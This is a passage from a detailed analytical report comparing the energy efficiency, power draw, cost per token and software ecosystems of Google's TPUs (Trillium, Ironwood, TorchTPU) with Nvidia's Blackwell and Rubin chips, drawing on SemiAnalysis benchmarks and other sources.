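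3. Making the hardware, building the data centre and disposing of the chips add 38 grams, spread over a life of six years. The total is 156 grams.

Without the credit for clean energy, electricity alone would account for 316 grams. Schneider and colleagues conclude that electricity causes about 70% of a TPU's lifetime emissions with the credit and about 90% without it, so a more efficient chip reduces emissions far more than cleaner manufacturing does.

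The figures also imply that the average Trillium chip in Google's fleet performed about 96 trillion operations per second, roughly a tenth of its advertised peak. This average includes idle time, when a machine still draws about 60% of its usual power.

Even between two Google chips, Trillium and TPU v5e, the gain in energy efficiency depends heavily on how it is measured. Google reported on a slide that Trillium was over 67% more energy-efficient. Across Google's fleet, Trillium did 2.5 times as many operations per kilowatt-hour as TPU v5e. But Schneider and colleagues ran the same two training jobs on both chips, and their measurements of power and step time imply that Trillium did only 1.56 times as much training per joule on one job and 1.34 times on the other.

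On the second job, Trillium also performed about 29% more operations than v5e for the same training step. Trillium's arrays are four times as large as v5e's, so padding could be the reason if the chip's counters include multiplications by zero. The study does not explain the difference. Because of the extra operations, operations per joule overstates how efficiently Trillium did the job compared with v5e.

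*AI infrastructure efficiency* (Huang and Patterson, 2026) updated the study for Ironwood. In January 2026, Ironwood's emissions per operation were 3.7 times lower than those of TPU v5p. The emissions per operation of v5e had fallen by 43% in 15 months, which the paper attributed to a 72% rise in average utilisation. Cleaner power may also have helped, because the two v5e measurements used electricity data from different years.

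Google's other claims for Ironwood also compare it with older TPUs. According to Data Center Dynamics, Vahdat said Ironwood was nearly 30 times as power-efficient as Google's first Cloud TPU. That figure is a good measure of Google's progress, but it is of little use to a customer choosing between Ironwood and Blackwell.

### How much power the current chips draw

Google has said that 9,216 Ironwood chips need nearly 10 megawatts. xpu.pub concludes that each chip needs about 1 kilowatt, roughly as much as Nvidia's Blackwell. The table compares that figure with those for Nvidia's chips.

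| Chip | Power | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Ironwood | about 1,085 W | 10 megawatts divided by 9,216 chips |
| B200 | 1,000 W | limit of the GPU alone in an eight-GPU server |
| B300 | 1,100 W | limit of the GPU alone in an eight-GPU server |
| Rubin | about 1.4 times a GB300 | estimate that includes each GPU's share of the data centre's other power |

The Rubin estimate comes from two ratios that Ibarra and colleagues give for very fast responses. Rubin produced about 5 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB300 and 5.4 times as many per megawatt. In their model, an hour on Rubin costs 1.5 times as much, so each Rubin GPU must have produced about 7.6 times as many tokens per hour. Dividing 7.6 by 5.4 gives about 1.4 times as much power per GPU.

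The Nvidia figures leave out the host computers and the network. If Google's 10 megawatts covers only the chips, xpu.pub is right and Ironwood draws about as much power as Blackwell. If it also covers the host computers and the network, Ironwood draws considerably less.

Google's emissions data allow a rough estimate of Ironwood's power use. Without the credit for clean energy, the electricity for 10¹⁸ operations caused 712 grams of emissions on v5p and 195 on Ironwood, so v5p used about 3.65 times as much energy per operation. Ironwood also performed about five times as many operations per second, so its average power was about 5 / 3.65 = 1.37 times that of v5p. Schneider and colleagues measured 544 watts for each v5p chip with its share of the host, which would put Ironwood at about 750 watts.

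That is 69% of 1,085 watts. If the hosts and network drew power in addition to the 1,085 watts, it would be a much smaller share of the maximum, so the 10 megawatts probably covers more than the chips. This is weak evidence, because v5p may have drawn more power in 2026 than in the earlier study.

Anthropic's order is consistent with either reading of Google's figure. Techzine reports that the order covers up to one million TPUs and more than a gigawatt of capacity in 2026, which works out to more than 1 kilowatt per chip if all of them are running by then.

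At 1,085 watts per chip, a rack of 64 Ironwoods draws about 69 kilowatts. The GPUs in an NVL72 rack would draw 72 kilowatts even at the B200's 1,000 watts each, not counting the processors and switches. Nvidia's racks are also becoming much denser. Peake gives 600 kilowatts for a rack of Rubin Ultra, the version planned for 2027.

### Tokens per joule for Ironwood and Blackwell

In the September inference test, Ibarra and colleagues measured 9,364 tokens per second per chip on Ironwood, 8,903 on the B200 and 8,925 on the B300, with each user receiving 20 tokens per second. Dividing these speeds by power gives tokens per joule.

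The result depends on how much power is added for the rest of the system. The table includes an assumed 50% on top of the chip's power for everything outside the chip. In Google's older v5p machines, the host added 213 watts per chip, or 64% of the chip's power.

| Assumption about power | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures as published | 8.6 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Google's figure covers the whole system, so only Nvidia's chips need the extra 50% | 8.6 | 5.9 | 5.4 |
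| Google's figure covers only the chips, so all three need the extra 50% | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.4 |

Ironwood is about 3% less efficient than the B200 in the first and last rows, and 45% more efficient in the middle row. The uncertainty about power affects the comparison much more than Ironwood's 5% lead in speed.

The range is just as wide for faster responses. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood would be 18% ahead of the B200 if Google's figure covers the whole system, and 21% behind if it covers only the chips.

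These figures are based on the chips' maximum power, which they probably did not draw. Ironwood and the B200 used only about 7% of their peak arithmetic in this test, and a GPU that is idle much of the time can draw far less than its limit. If one chip drew 20% less than its maximum, its tokens per joule would be 25% higher. To get a reliable answer, a buyer would have to measure power at the rack while running their own model.

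### Nvidia's claims per megawatt

Nvidia's largest claims also depend on the baseline. Converge Digest reports that the GB300 NVL72 delivers up to 50 times the throughput per megawatt of Hopper. "Up to" matters because an older system can reach very high speeds per user only by serving very few people at once. Its total throughput at those speeds is close to zero, so almost any newer system looks far better.

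Rubin's results show the same effect. The tenfold gain that Nvidia and CoreWeave emphasised had a GB200 with software from 2025 as its baseline. Ibarra and colleagues used CoreWeave's unverified figures to compare Rubin with a GB300 running the software of July 2026:

- Up to 100 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced nearly twice as many tokens per megawatt.
- At around 200, it produced about four times as many.
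- At 300, it produced 5.4 times as many, mostly because the GB300 could barely serve anyone at that speed.

A company that sells ordinary chatbot responses should expect power efficiency to improve about twofold, and one that sells very fast responses could expect it to improve fourfold or more.

At 300 tokens per second per user, Rubin produced 96,446 tokens per second per megawatt, or about 0.1 tokens per joule. This is not comparable with Ironwood's 8.6 tokens per joule, because the Rubin figure counts only generated tokens, while about eight ninths of Ironwood's were prompt tokens. The Rubin test also used a different model and gave each user 15 times the speed.

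On paper, Rubin is very likely more efficient than Ironwood. It has 3.8 times Ironwood's dense FP8 peak. If a GB300 needs 1,650 watts, the same as a B300 with the extra 50%, Rubin would need about 2,300 watts, or 1.4 to 2.1 times as much as Ironwood, and would do 1.8 to 2.7 times as much peak arithmetic per watt. The lead would be smaller if the GB300 draws more than the B300, which is plausible because Nvidia rates it as faster.

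By the same method, to match a Rubin GPU's peak dense FP4 performance per watt, Google's next chips could draw at most 36% as much power as the GPU for the TPU 8t and 29% for the TPU 8i. Decode depends more on memory bandwidth, and the 8i could draw up to 39% as much power as a Rubin GPU and still match its bandwidth per watt.

### Cooling

Cooling determines how much of a site's electricity reaches the chips. Jouppi and colleagues used an average ratio of 1.57 between a site's total power and the power its computers use. At that ratio, a 100-megawatt site has about 64 megawatts for its computers. At Google's ratio of 1.10, it has about 91, or 43% more. For the owner of an inefficient building, better cooling could therefore be worth as much as switching from one company's chips to the other's.

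Google cools some TPUs with air and others with liquid. In the liquid-cooled racks, valves adjust the flow of coolant to each chip's workload, so the system doesn't waste energy cooling idle chips.

Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin racks to work with coolant as warm as 45 °C. Outside air can usually cool water that warm, so a data centre built for these racks can do without chillers, the refrigeration machines that use much of a cooling system's power. Ibarra and colleagues left this saving out of their comparison because most owners design their buildings to hold many kinds of hardware.

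## Cost per unit of work

Over most of the September 2026 inference test, Ironwood processed tokens more cheaply than Nvidia's B200, even at speeds where it was the slower chip, because an hour on it cost less. This result depends on SemiAnalysis' estimates of hourly costs and on who is paying, since an hour on Ironwood costs a different amount for Google, for a company that buys the chips and for a company that rents them.

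### From hourly cost to cost per token

The cost of a token is the chip's hourly cost divided by the number of tokens it processes in an hour. Prices are usually per million tokens, which gives this formula:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost × 1,000,000 / (tokens per second × 3,600)

In the September test, a B200 at its busiest setting processed 8,903 tokens per second, or 32.05 million per hour. If an hour costs $1.73, a million tokens cost 5.4 cents. Eight ninths of the tokens processed were prompt tokens, so a million generated tokens cost about 49 cents.

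A cost comparison is fair only if both chips serve each user at the same speed. SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* compares chips at 50 tokens per second per user, so that no chip can rank first on throughput measured at an unusably slow speed.

### Who earns a margin on each chip

Nvidia sells its products for about four times what they cost to make, a gross margin of about 75%, according to Patel and colleagues. It earns a margin on the whole system, including the processors, switches, network cards, memory and cables. Google pays Broadcom a high margin on the TPU, the most expensive part of the system, but this adds up to much less than Nvidia's margin. Google adds its own margin when it supplies TPUs to other companies.

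An hour on an Ironwood can therefore have several prices:

- Google's own cost is about $1.03, according to SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO*.
- A company that buys Ironwoods pays about $1.21, a figure that follows from the September results. It includes the sellers' margins.
- Anthropic's negotiated rent was about $1.60, as Patel and colleagues estimated in November 2025. They put this at the low end of the prices they had heard, because Anthropic orders so many chips and helps Google plan new ones.
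- A customer with no bargaining power pays the list price, which is normally the highest.

Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's purchase of 400,000 Ironwoods in finished racks was worth about $10 billion, or $25,000 per chip. Spread over five years, that is 57 cents an hour, so a bit more than half of the $1.21 would go to finance, electricity, the building and other costs. They estimate that Anthropic's contract to rent another 600,000 was worth about $42 billion, or $70,000 per chip. At $1.60 an hour, $70,000 rents a chip for almost exactly five years. Haranas quotes Kurian as saying that most of the value of Google's infrastructure contracts is in five-year commitments.

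### The September test in dollars

When each user received 20 tokens per second, Ironwood was about 5% faster than the B200 and B300. Ibarra and colleagues calculated that a company buying the chips would process 50.4% more tokens per dollar with Ironwood than with the B200, and 96.0% more than with the B300. At Google's own cost of $1.03 an hour, Ironwood's advantage was 76.7% over the B200 and 130.2% over the B300.

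SemiAnalysis sells its full cost breakdown to subscribers, but the purchaser's hourly cost can be calculated from published numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* lists the hourly cost to a very large cloud company that owns its GPUs as $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300.

1. At $1.73 an hour, the B200's 32.05 million tokens per hour come to 18.5 million tokens per dollar.
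2. Ironwood's 50.4% advantage means 27.9 million tokens per dollar.
3. Ironwood processed 33.71 million tokens per hour, so the hour must have cost 33.71 / 27.9 = $1.21.

The B300's numbers also give $1.21. Nearly all of Ironwood's advantage over the B200 comes from its lower price, which alone would give it 43% more tokens per dollar. Its 5% higher speed raises that to 50%.

The 96% advantage over the B300 is less meaningful. The B300 costs 31% more per hour than the B200 but was hardly faster in this test. The test left out FP4, where the B300 has its biggest speed advantage. A buyer who only needs FP8 could choose the B200. Even in FP4, the newer chip isn't always the better buy. SemiAnalysis found the GB200 12% to 18% cheaper per token than the GB300 when running a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.

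The table shows the cost per million tokens, including prompt tokens. The $1.03 and $1.60 columns rescale the published results for a purchased Ironwood.

| Condition | Ironwood at $1.03 (Google's own cost) | Ironwood at $1.21 (purchased) | Ironwood at $1.60 (2025 rent) | B200 at $1.73 | B300 at $2.26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second per user | $0.031 | $0.036 | $0.047 | $0.054 | $0.070 |
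| Median response time of 20 seconds | $0.083 | $0.098 | $0.130 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| 100 tokens per second per user | $0.154 | $0.181 | $0.239 | $0.222 | $0.276 |

A purchased Ironwood is cheaper per token than a B200 as long as it produces more than 70% of the B200's output ($1.21 divided by $1.73). Against a B300, the threshold is 54%. At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood was about 14% slower than the B200 but about 19% cheaper per token. At a response time of around 30 seconds, Ironwood's output fell below 70% of the B200's, so the B200 was cheaper.

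A 30% discount would lower the B200's hourly cost to $1.21, the same as Ironwood's. Ironwood would then be cheaper per unit of work only where it was faster. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about that percentage on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to switch.

In a separate comparison, the GB300 NVL72 delivered about 30% more tokens per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times. Ibarra and colleagues based that figure on what Ironwood costs Google. For a company paying $1.21, the GB300's advantage would be about 53%. The GB300 was using disaggregated serving and Ironwood was not.

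### What renting does to the advantage

If Ironwood rents for $1.60 an hour, it needs 92% of a B200's output to match the B200's cost per token. At the busiest setting, it would process 14% more tokens per dollar than the B200. But it would cost 8% more per token at 100 tokens per second per user, and 22% more at a response time of 20 seconds.

This comparison overstates Ironwood's cost relative to the B200's, because Ironwood's rent includes the cloud company's profit and the B200's $1.73 does not. A company that rents B200s also pays for a cloud company's profit. The two figures are from different years, and the estimated costs of both companies' chips have fallen since the rent was estimated.

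Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Anthropic's rent was up to 30% below the hourly cost of a GB200 and 41% below that of a GB300, which implies hourly costs of about $2.29 and $2.71. By July 2026, SemiAnalysis had lowered its estimates to $1.86 and $2.31, and its estimate of Google's own cost for an Ironwood from about $1.28 to $1.03. If Google applied the same markup to the lower cost, a new contract like Anthropic's would cost about $1.29 an hour, not much more than buying. It is unclear how much of the change comes from cheaper hardware and how much from new assumptions in the model.

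### SemiAnalysis' interests

SemiAnalysis earns money from these estimates by selling models of chip shipments, data centres and hourly costs to investors and other institutions. It advertises these models in the same articles that report its test results. It was early to report that Google would sell TPUs to other companies, and Shan and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that it had been "proven right over and over again". The firm's reputation therefore benefits if TPUs succeed. Ibarra and colleagues also list SemiAnalysis, Google and two software companies as working on improvements to TPU software.

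SemiAnalysis does publish results that favour Nvidia, and its benchmark is open source, so other engineers can repeat the speed tests. The hourly cost of an Ironwood is much harder to check, and the conclusions are sensitive to it. If a purchased Ironwood cost 20% more than SemiAnalysis estimates, or about $1.45 an hour, its advantage over the B200 at the busiest setting would fall from 50% to 25%. At 100 tokens per second per user, the two chips would cost almost the same per token.

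### AgentX and the cost of running agents

The September test used random prompts, but many companies now spend most of their inference budget on agents that work through long tasks. In August, *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced an open-source benchmark for this kind of work. The benchmark replays real coding sessions in which the model repeatedly receives the conversation so far, calls tools and starts helper agents.

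The first dataset came from 393 sessions shared by users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. More than 95% of the input can come from a stored KV cache, so a typical request leaves at most about 7,100 new input tokens to process, slightly fewer than a whole prompt in the September test. But each output token depends on a context about 17 times as long as in that test, so the size and speed of the cache matter much more.

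Shan and colleagues published the first Ironwood results on 5 November 2026. The table shows how many tokens Ironwood processed per dollar, based on the cost to outside customers.

| Model | Number format on Ironwood | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark Open (Meta) | 4-bit weights in Nvidia's NVFP4 format | competitive with Nvidia |
| GLM-5.2 | FP8 | 1.2 to 2.7 times as many as the B200, B300 and AMD's MI355X in FP8, but fewer than Nvidia's chips in FP4 |
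| Qwen3.5 397B | FP8 | more than the GB300 in FP8 at every speed per user, and at least about as many as the GB300 in FP4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4-bit weights in the MXFP4 format | competitive with the GB300 NVL72, and 1.15 to 2.5 times as many as the GB200, B200, B300 and MI355X |

The GLM-5.2 range covers speeds from 60 to 300 tokens per second per user. This is a change from September, when Ironwood lost most of its advantage as responses got faster.

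Outside developers submitted two of the results. RadixArk, which makes the serving software SGLang, submitted the one for Muse Spark Open, and Inferact submitted the one for Kimi K3. Ironwood did fairly well on Muse Spark Open even though Meta had designed the model around GPUs. These results suggest that engineers outside Google can now run models on Ironwood at competitive cost, although RadixArk and Inferact both work closely with Google.

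The Qwen3.5 result also shows how much software matters. In September, Ironwood trailed the GB300 at medium response times without disaggregated serving. Two months later, it used disaggregated serving through the open-source program llm-d and beat the GB300 in FP8. The workloads differed, so better software may not explain the whole change.

### Whether FP4 gives the same answers

For GLM-5.2, which chip is cheapest depends on whether the customer accepts FP4. Nvidia's chips cost less per token in that format, but Shan and colleagues say it makes the model less accurate, so they treat FP8 against FP8 as the fair comparison. If a customer's own tests show no difference in the answers, Nvidia's chips are the cheaper choice for this model. But if the customer's agents make more mistakes in FP4, repeating failed coding sessions could easily cancel out the savings.

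This objection is weaker for Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open, because Ironwood also used 4-bit weights for them. Ironwood was competitive on both models even without FP4 arithmetic, so these two results are better evidence for it than a win in FP8 alone.

Nvidia responded to the Qwen3.5 result by submitting a faster FP4 version for the GB300. Shan and colleagues report that Ironwood in FP8 still processed 1.64 times as many tokens per dollar over most of the range. Elsewhere in the same article, they describe Ironwood as on a par with the GB300 in FP4, so the size of the lead is uncertain. They think Nvidia could regain a slight lead with FP4 after more work, but not with FP8 for some models.

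### Cheaper than Blackwell, but perhaps not than Rubin

These comparisons are with Blackwell, and Nvidia has since released Rubin. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Delivers Up to 30x Higher Agentic AI Throughput* reports Nvidia's claim that Rubin cuts the cost per million tokens in AgentX by up to 35 times. The baseline is Nvidia's Grace Blackwell system, probably at speeds it can barely reach.

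In SemiAnalysis' more cautious comparison, based on CoreWeave's unverified figures, Rubin produced about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200 at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about three times as many at 200. Ironwood's lead over a group of chips that included the GB200 was 1.15 to 2.5 times on Kimi K3. Rubin could therefore match or beat Ironwood on cost, especially for fast responses, but the figures come from different models and workloads.

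Like Ironwood, Amazon's Trainium3 is a cheaper alternative to Blackwell. Amazon submitted the chip to AgentX on 25 November, and Faisal reports that it delivered up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as the GB300 in preview results. Nvidia's high margin leaves room for any large company that can design a decent chip and write software for it to compete on price.

### Break-even utilisation in training

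For training, the useful unit of work is an arithmetic operation that contributes to the model. The cost per useful operation is the chip's hourly cost divided by the product of its peak speed and its utilisation. A cheaper chip can therefore run at lower utilisation than an expensive one and still cost the same per useful operation.

In November 2025, Patel and colleagues calculated how low Ironwood's utilisation could fall before it lost its advantage over a GB300 running at 30%. The answer was about 19% for Anthropic, which paid rent, and about 15% for Google. Anthropic's figure follows from numbers given earlier:

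1. An hour on Ironwood cost Anthropic 41% less, or 59% of the cost of an hour on a GB300.
2. The GB300's peak speed is about 8% higher, so Ironwood has to make up for that.
3. The break-even utilisation is 30% × 0.59 × 1.08, or about 19%.

Patel and colleagues consider Anthropic's engineers very good and the TPU's advertised peak more realistic than Nvidia's, so they think Anthropic can reach 40% of that peak. Anthropic's cost per useful operation would then be about 52% lower than on a GB300 running at 30% of its own peak. Under the same assumption, Google's cost would be 62% lower.

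Much of this saving comes from the assumption that TPUs reach higher utilisation. If both chips ran at 30% utilisation, Anthropic would save about 36%. If a company's engineers got 45% utilisation from a GB300, Ironwood's break-even utilisation would rise to about 29%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the engineers who adapt the software, which matters much more to a company with a thousand chips than to one with a million.

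SemiAnalysis' newer estimates lead to a similar result for a company that buys its chips. With Ironwood at $1.21 an hour and the GB300 at $2.31, the break-even utilisation is about 17%.

The November 2026 round of MLPerf allows a rough check against measured training times. In the reinforcement-learning test, Ironwood used 11,533 chip-minutes and Rubin used 10,691. At $1.21 per chip-hour, the Ironwood run would cost about $233. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour on Rubin costs 1.5 times as much as an hour on a GB300, or about $3.47, so Nvidia's run would cost about $617. Nvidia's cluster was 60% larger, which probably made each GPU less productive, but even if a smaller cluster had needed a third fewer chip-minutes, the run would still cost about $410. This is only one test, and much of its work depends on things other than the chip's peak speed.

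### When TPUs cost five times as much

In 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and hardware, compared the cost of running Llama 3.3 70B on different chips at 30 tokens per second per user. It divided each chip's rental price by its throughput. Aigazine reports that a million tokens cost $1.06 on Nvidia's H100, $2.24 on AMD's MI300X and $5.13 on Google's TPU v6e (Trillium). Several Nvidia systems, including some with Blackwell chips, cost between $1.06 and $1.45.

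A smaller test had a similar result. Ronan's *TPU vs GPU* compared Trillium with Nvidia's H100 and H200, running Google's own open model Gemma 27B with vLLM on each. Nvidia's chips were four to five times cheaper.

These results don't necessarily contradict Patel and colleagues, who called Trillium unbeatable value for expert engineers, because the tests put the chip at a disadvantage in several ways:

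- Trillium has only 32 GB of memory, so Llama 3.3 70B needs at least five chips if its weights are in 16 bits. The chips then have to exchange data for every token.
- Llama 3's head dimension of 128 fills at most half of Trillium's arrays during attention.
- vLLM's earlier support for TPUs translated programs from PyTorch into another framework, JAX. Ibarra and colleagues say these layers caused many problems, and Google is replacing them with TorchTPU.
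- Large customers negotiate discounts, which a comparison at list price leaves out.

A discount alone could not explain a gap this large, because Trillium's rent would have to fall by 79% to match the H100's cost per token. Trillium must also have processed far fewer tokens per dollar than SemiAnalysis thinks it can with better software. Artificial Analysis' result was probably a fair guide for a small company that rented a few Trillium chips in 2025 and ran a popular open model on them. It is little help in estimating what Anthropic would pay on Ironwood, which has six times as much memory.

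Buyers can't meaningfully compare two chips by taking one chip's cost per token from SemiAnalysis and the other's from Artificial Analysis, because the firms used different prices and test conditions. SemiAnalysis measured 6,127 tokens per second on a B200 running Llama 3.3 70B at 50 tokens per second per user. At $1.73 an hour, that is about 8 cents per million tokens, less than a thirteenth of Artificial Analysis's lowest figure for the same model.

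### Google's claims about its own chips

*TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026) reports that Kurian said in September 2026 that TPUs offer 2.7 times the price-performance in training and 80% more in inference, but it gives no baseline. The baseline is very likely Ironwood, not an Nvidia chip. Spheron, which rents out GPUs, interprets the 80% as the TPU 8i's gain over Ironwood. The TPU 8t's peak performance in FP4 is also 2.7 times Ironwood's peak in FP8. If the training figure comes from that comparison, a customer who stays with FP8 would get only about 1.4 times the performance at the same price.

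Google has often compared its new TPUs with older ones. Data Center Frontier's *Google's TPU Roadmap* reports that Trillium has 4.7 times the performance per chip of v5e. Google advertised Ironwood as having ten times the peak performance of v5p and more than four times the performance of Trillium.

Kurian claims that Google's own chips pay for themselves in half the time GPUs take. He also told investors that Google's AI servers as a whole pay for themselves in less than two years. SemiAnalysis' estimates make a fast payback plausible. At $1.60 an hour, an Ironwood in constant use brings in about $14,000 a year. If the chip cost Google $25,000, as much as Anthropic paid for each of its own, Google would recover the price in about 1.8 years, not counting electricity and the building. To recover it much faster, Google would have to pay less for the chip or charge most customers more than $1.60.

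Nvidia makes a similar claim to the companies that buy its systems, advertising that a $5 million investment in a GB200 NVL72 generates $75 million in token revenue, a 15-fold return. Over five years of constant use, that revenue would be about $24 an hour for each of the 72 GPUs, roughly 13 times SemiAnalysis's estimate of the hourly cost of a GB200. An owner could earn that much only by selling nearly all of its tokens at a high price for years, while newer chips keep making tokens cheaper.

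## Software and the cost of switching

Ironwood's lower cost per token only helps a company whose software runs well on TPUs. Most AI developers write their programs in PyTorch, a framework developed mainly on Nvidia's GPUs. In October 2026, Google released TorchTPU, which lets many of these programs run on TPUs with very little rewriting, but making them run fast can still take months of specialist work. The cost of that work grows much more slowly than the number of chips, so switching is easier to justify for large buyers.

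### From PyTorch to the chip

Facebook, now Meta, began developing PyTorch in 2016. Сизов (2026), in *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia*, cites an estimate that 85% of AI applications use it. A PyTorch program describes a model as a series of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. Each operation, such as multiplying two matrices, needs a kernel, a small program for a particular type of chip.

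On an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch usually takes the kernel from one of the libraries of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and runs it immediately. Engineers call this eager mode. They can stop the program after any line and look at the numbers, which makes mistakes easier to find. For more speed, they can use torch.compile, which records many operations as a graph. Its Inductor component then generates kernels that combine several operations, so the chip reads and writes memory less often.

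Google's software for TPUs relies much more on a compiler. Developers traditionally write the model in JAX, Google's Python framework. JAX records a whole step of the program as a graph, and the XLA compiler turns the graph into instructions for the TPU. Google's engineers explain on the vLLM blog that developers write code as if for one enormous device, and XLA divides the work among the chips. Because XLA processes the whole program at once, it can also schedule communication and calculation to overlap. Engineers write kernels by hand in the Pallas language for the operations that matter most for speed.

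The main disadvantage is that XLA compiles a program for tensors of particular sizes and may have to recompile it when a batch or prompt has a new size. Serving software can avoid this by padding requests to a few standard sizes, but that wastes computation. Ibarra and colleagues describe a case in which the software always prepared for the largest number of requests it might receive. When Google's engineers made it prepare for roughly the actual number, throughput with 64 requests rose by 8%.

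### What CUDA lock-in consists of

A company can depend on CUDA even if its engineers have never written CUDA code. Patel and colleagues attribute Nvidia's software advantage partly to the many open-source libraries that run efficiently on its chips without adaptation.

Some of these libraries also rely on operations that GPUs do well. vLLM, for example, stores the KV cache in scattered blocks and looks up their addresses while the model runs, which TPUs handle poorly. Google's engineers had to write an attention kernel that fetches the next user's blocks while the chip works on the current user's. vLLM's usual method for mixture-of-experts models sorts tokens by expert, and TPUs are slow at sorting. Patel and colleagues report that a Google kernel without the sorting was three to four times as fast.

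Engineers' experience with CUDA is harder to replace than a software library. Far fewer developers outside Google know TPUs than know CUDA, so a company will find it harder to hire TPU developers, and its own engineers will find fewer people who have already solved the same problem. Small mistakes can make a model run much slower. Sail Research ran Google's Gemma model on Trillium and found that the serving software processed prompt tokens in blocks of 32 by default. In some of Gemma's layers, the next 1,024 tokens all need the same stored data, so the chip fetched that data at least 32 times. An engineer who knew where to look could fix this by changing one setting. Raising the block size to 512 made these layers run almost six times as fast.

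Finally, new open models usually run on Nvidia's chips on the day their developers release them. In September 2026, according to Ibarra and colleagues, the two main open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, concentrated their release-day support on Nvidia, with passable support for AMD. Kimi K3 was out by early August, but in September Google still listed it among the models it planned to support in its new software. SemiAnalysis published the first TPU result for the model on 5 November. Such a delay could lose customers for a company that sells access to the newest open models, but it doesn't affect an AI lab that runs only its own.

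### PyTorch/XLA and Meta's cancelled contracts

Google has tried three times to make PyTorch work well on TPUs. In 2020 it introduced PyTorch/XLA, which Google Cloud promoted to organisations that had already invested in PyTorch.

PyTorch/XLA is "lazy". When a program calls for an addition, the software records the operation but doesn't run it yet. It keeps recording operations until the program needs a result, for example to print how well training is going. XLA then compiles the recorded operations together, and the TPU runs them.

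This makes the program harder to debug, because an error may appear long after the line that caused it. *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026) adds that compilation was very slow and that developers had to change their code to mark the parts XLA should compile. PyTorch/XLA also required every chip to run the same program. In ordinary PyTorch, one process often does a little extra work, such as writing a log. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers had to remove such differences carefully. Lee Howes, one of Google's engineering leads, admitted that accessing TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult", according to The Stack.

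Meta's experience suggests that Google lost a major customer because of these problems. Patel and colleagues report that a couple of teams at FAIR, Meta's AI research group, used TPUs heavily through PyTorch/XLA from 2020 to 2023. Few others at Meta adopted it, and the company's leadership cancelled the contracts in 2023. Meta had created PyTorch, so hardly any customer could have been better prepared to deal with these problems.

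This account comes from SemiAnalysis. Software may not have been the only reason, because Nvidia's H100 was becoming available at about that time, with more than three times the peak 16-bit speed of TPU v4. But Google's later development of TorchTPU fits the software explanation. Patel and colleagues say Google developed it mainly for Meta, which has since become a TPU customer again and did not want to move to JAX.

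### TorchAX

In February 2025, a small team began adapting vLLM to TPUs with PyTorch/XLA. Within about two months, the team made Llama 3.1 8B run 3.6 times as fast on a Trillium chip, but it struggled to optimise the lower levels of the software. Google then moved vLLM to TorchAX, which lets developers keep a model in PyTorch while JAX does the computing. TorchAX wraps each JAX array in a PyTorch tensor and translates the model's operations on that tensor into JAX. The move raised throughput by about 20% without any changes to the models' code.

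LMSYS's *SGLang-Jax* (2025) introduced a separate SGLang serving program for TPUs, written in JAX, so developers could not simply reuse SGLang's existing PyTorch models.

The translation in TorchAX also caused problems. A serving program constantly changes its KV cache, but JAX can compile a step only if all its inputs and outputs are explicit. vLLM therefore had to pass the cache to JAX and get back an updated copy at each step. It also had to bypass torch.compile, which it normally uses to prepare models. When Google's engineers announced the new version, they were still working on kernels for very large mixture-of-experts models and for the type of attention DeepSeek uses. They said developers could use PyTorch models unchanged, but Patel and colleagues doubted this because vLLM supported so few models on TPUs.

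Google's engineers also found that a model translated by TorchAX ran about as fast as a simple rewrite in JAX. The larger speed gains came from redesigning the code for the TPU. This suggests that even a perfect translation from PyTorch would leave engineers with much of the work still to do.

### What TorchTPU changes

Google started TorchTPU with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025 and released it as open source on 20 October 2026. It makes the TPU an ordinary PyTorch device. In the simplest case, a developer replaces the word "cuda" with "tpu" in the line of code that assigns the model to a device.

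TorchTPU also brings eager mode to TPUs. In April, Basile and colleagues described three versions of it:

- Debug Eager runs one operation at a time and waits for each to finish. It is slow but good for finding errors.
- Strict Eager also sends operations one by one, but the processor does not wait for the TPU.
- Fused Eager combines operations into larger pieces before sending them, which makes it 50% to more than 100% faster than Strict Eager.

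For the highest speed, developers can use torch.compile. PyTorch records the graph as it would for a GPU, but XLA rather than Inductor compiles it. TorchTPU also lets chips run slightly different code, so the process that writes the log no longer causes problems.

According to Simpson, TorchTPU supports about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations, and the team checked that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, run without changes. According to a May announcement in PyTorch's documentation, TorchTPU, once released, would replace PyTorch/XLA. Ibarra and colleagues expect TorchAX to disappear soon too.

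Getting a model to run on a TPU is much easier than getting it to run fast. Simpson concedes that changing one word is not enough for peak speed, because a model's dimensions and operations may suit GPUs better. Narrow attention heads, for example, leave part of the TPU's arrays unused. Engineers also have to replace any handwritten CUDA kernels. They can write the replacements in Pallas or in Helion, a higher-level language that can generate Pallas code.

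Between April and June 2026, Google's engineers tuned Qwen3.5 to run about 3.1 times as fast on Ironwood for decode-heavy jobs and about 4.7 times as fast for prefill-heavy jobs, with 512 simultaneous requests. They reused kernels from earlier models and wrote new ones only for the unusual parts. Ironwood's best lead over the B200 in September was 50% more tokens per dollar, so the B200 would almost certainly have been cheaper per token than Ironwood running the April software.

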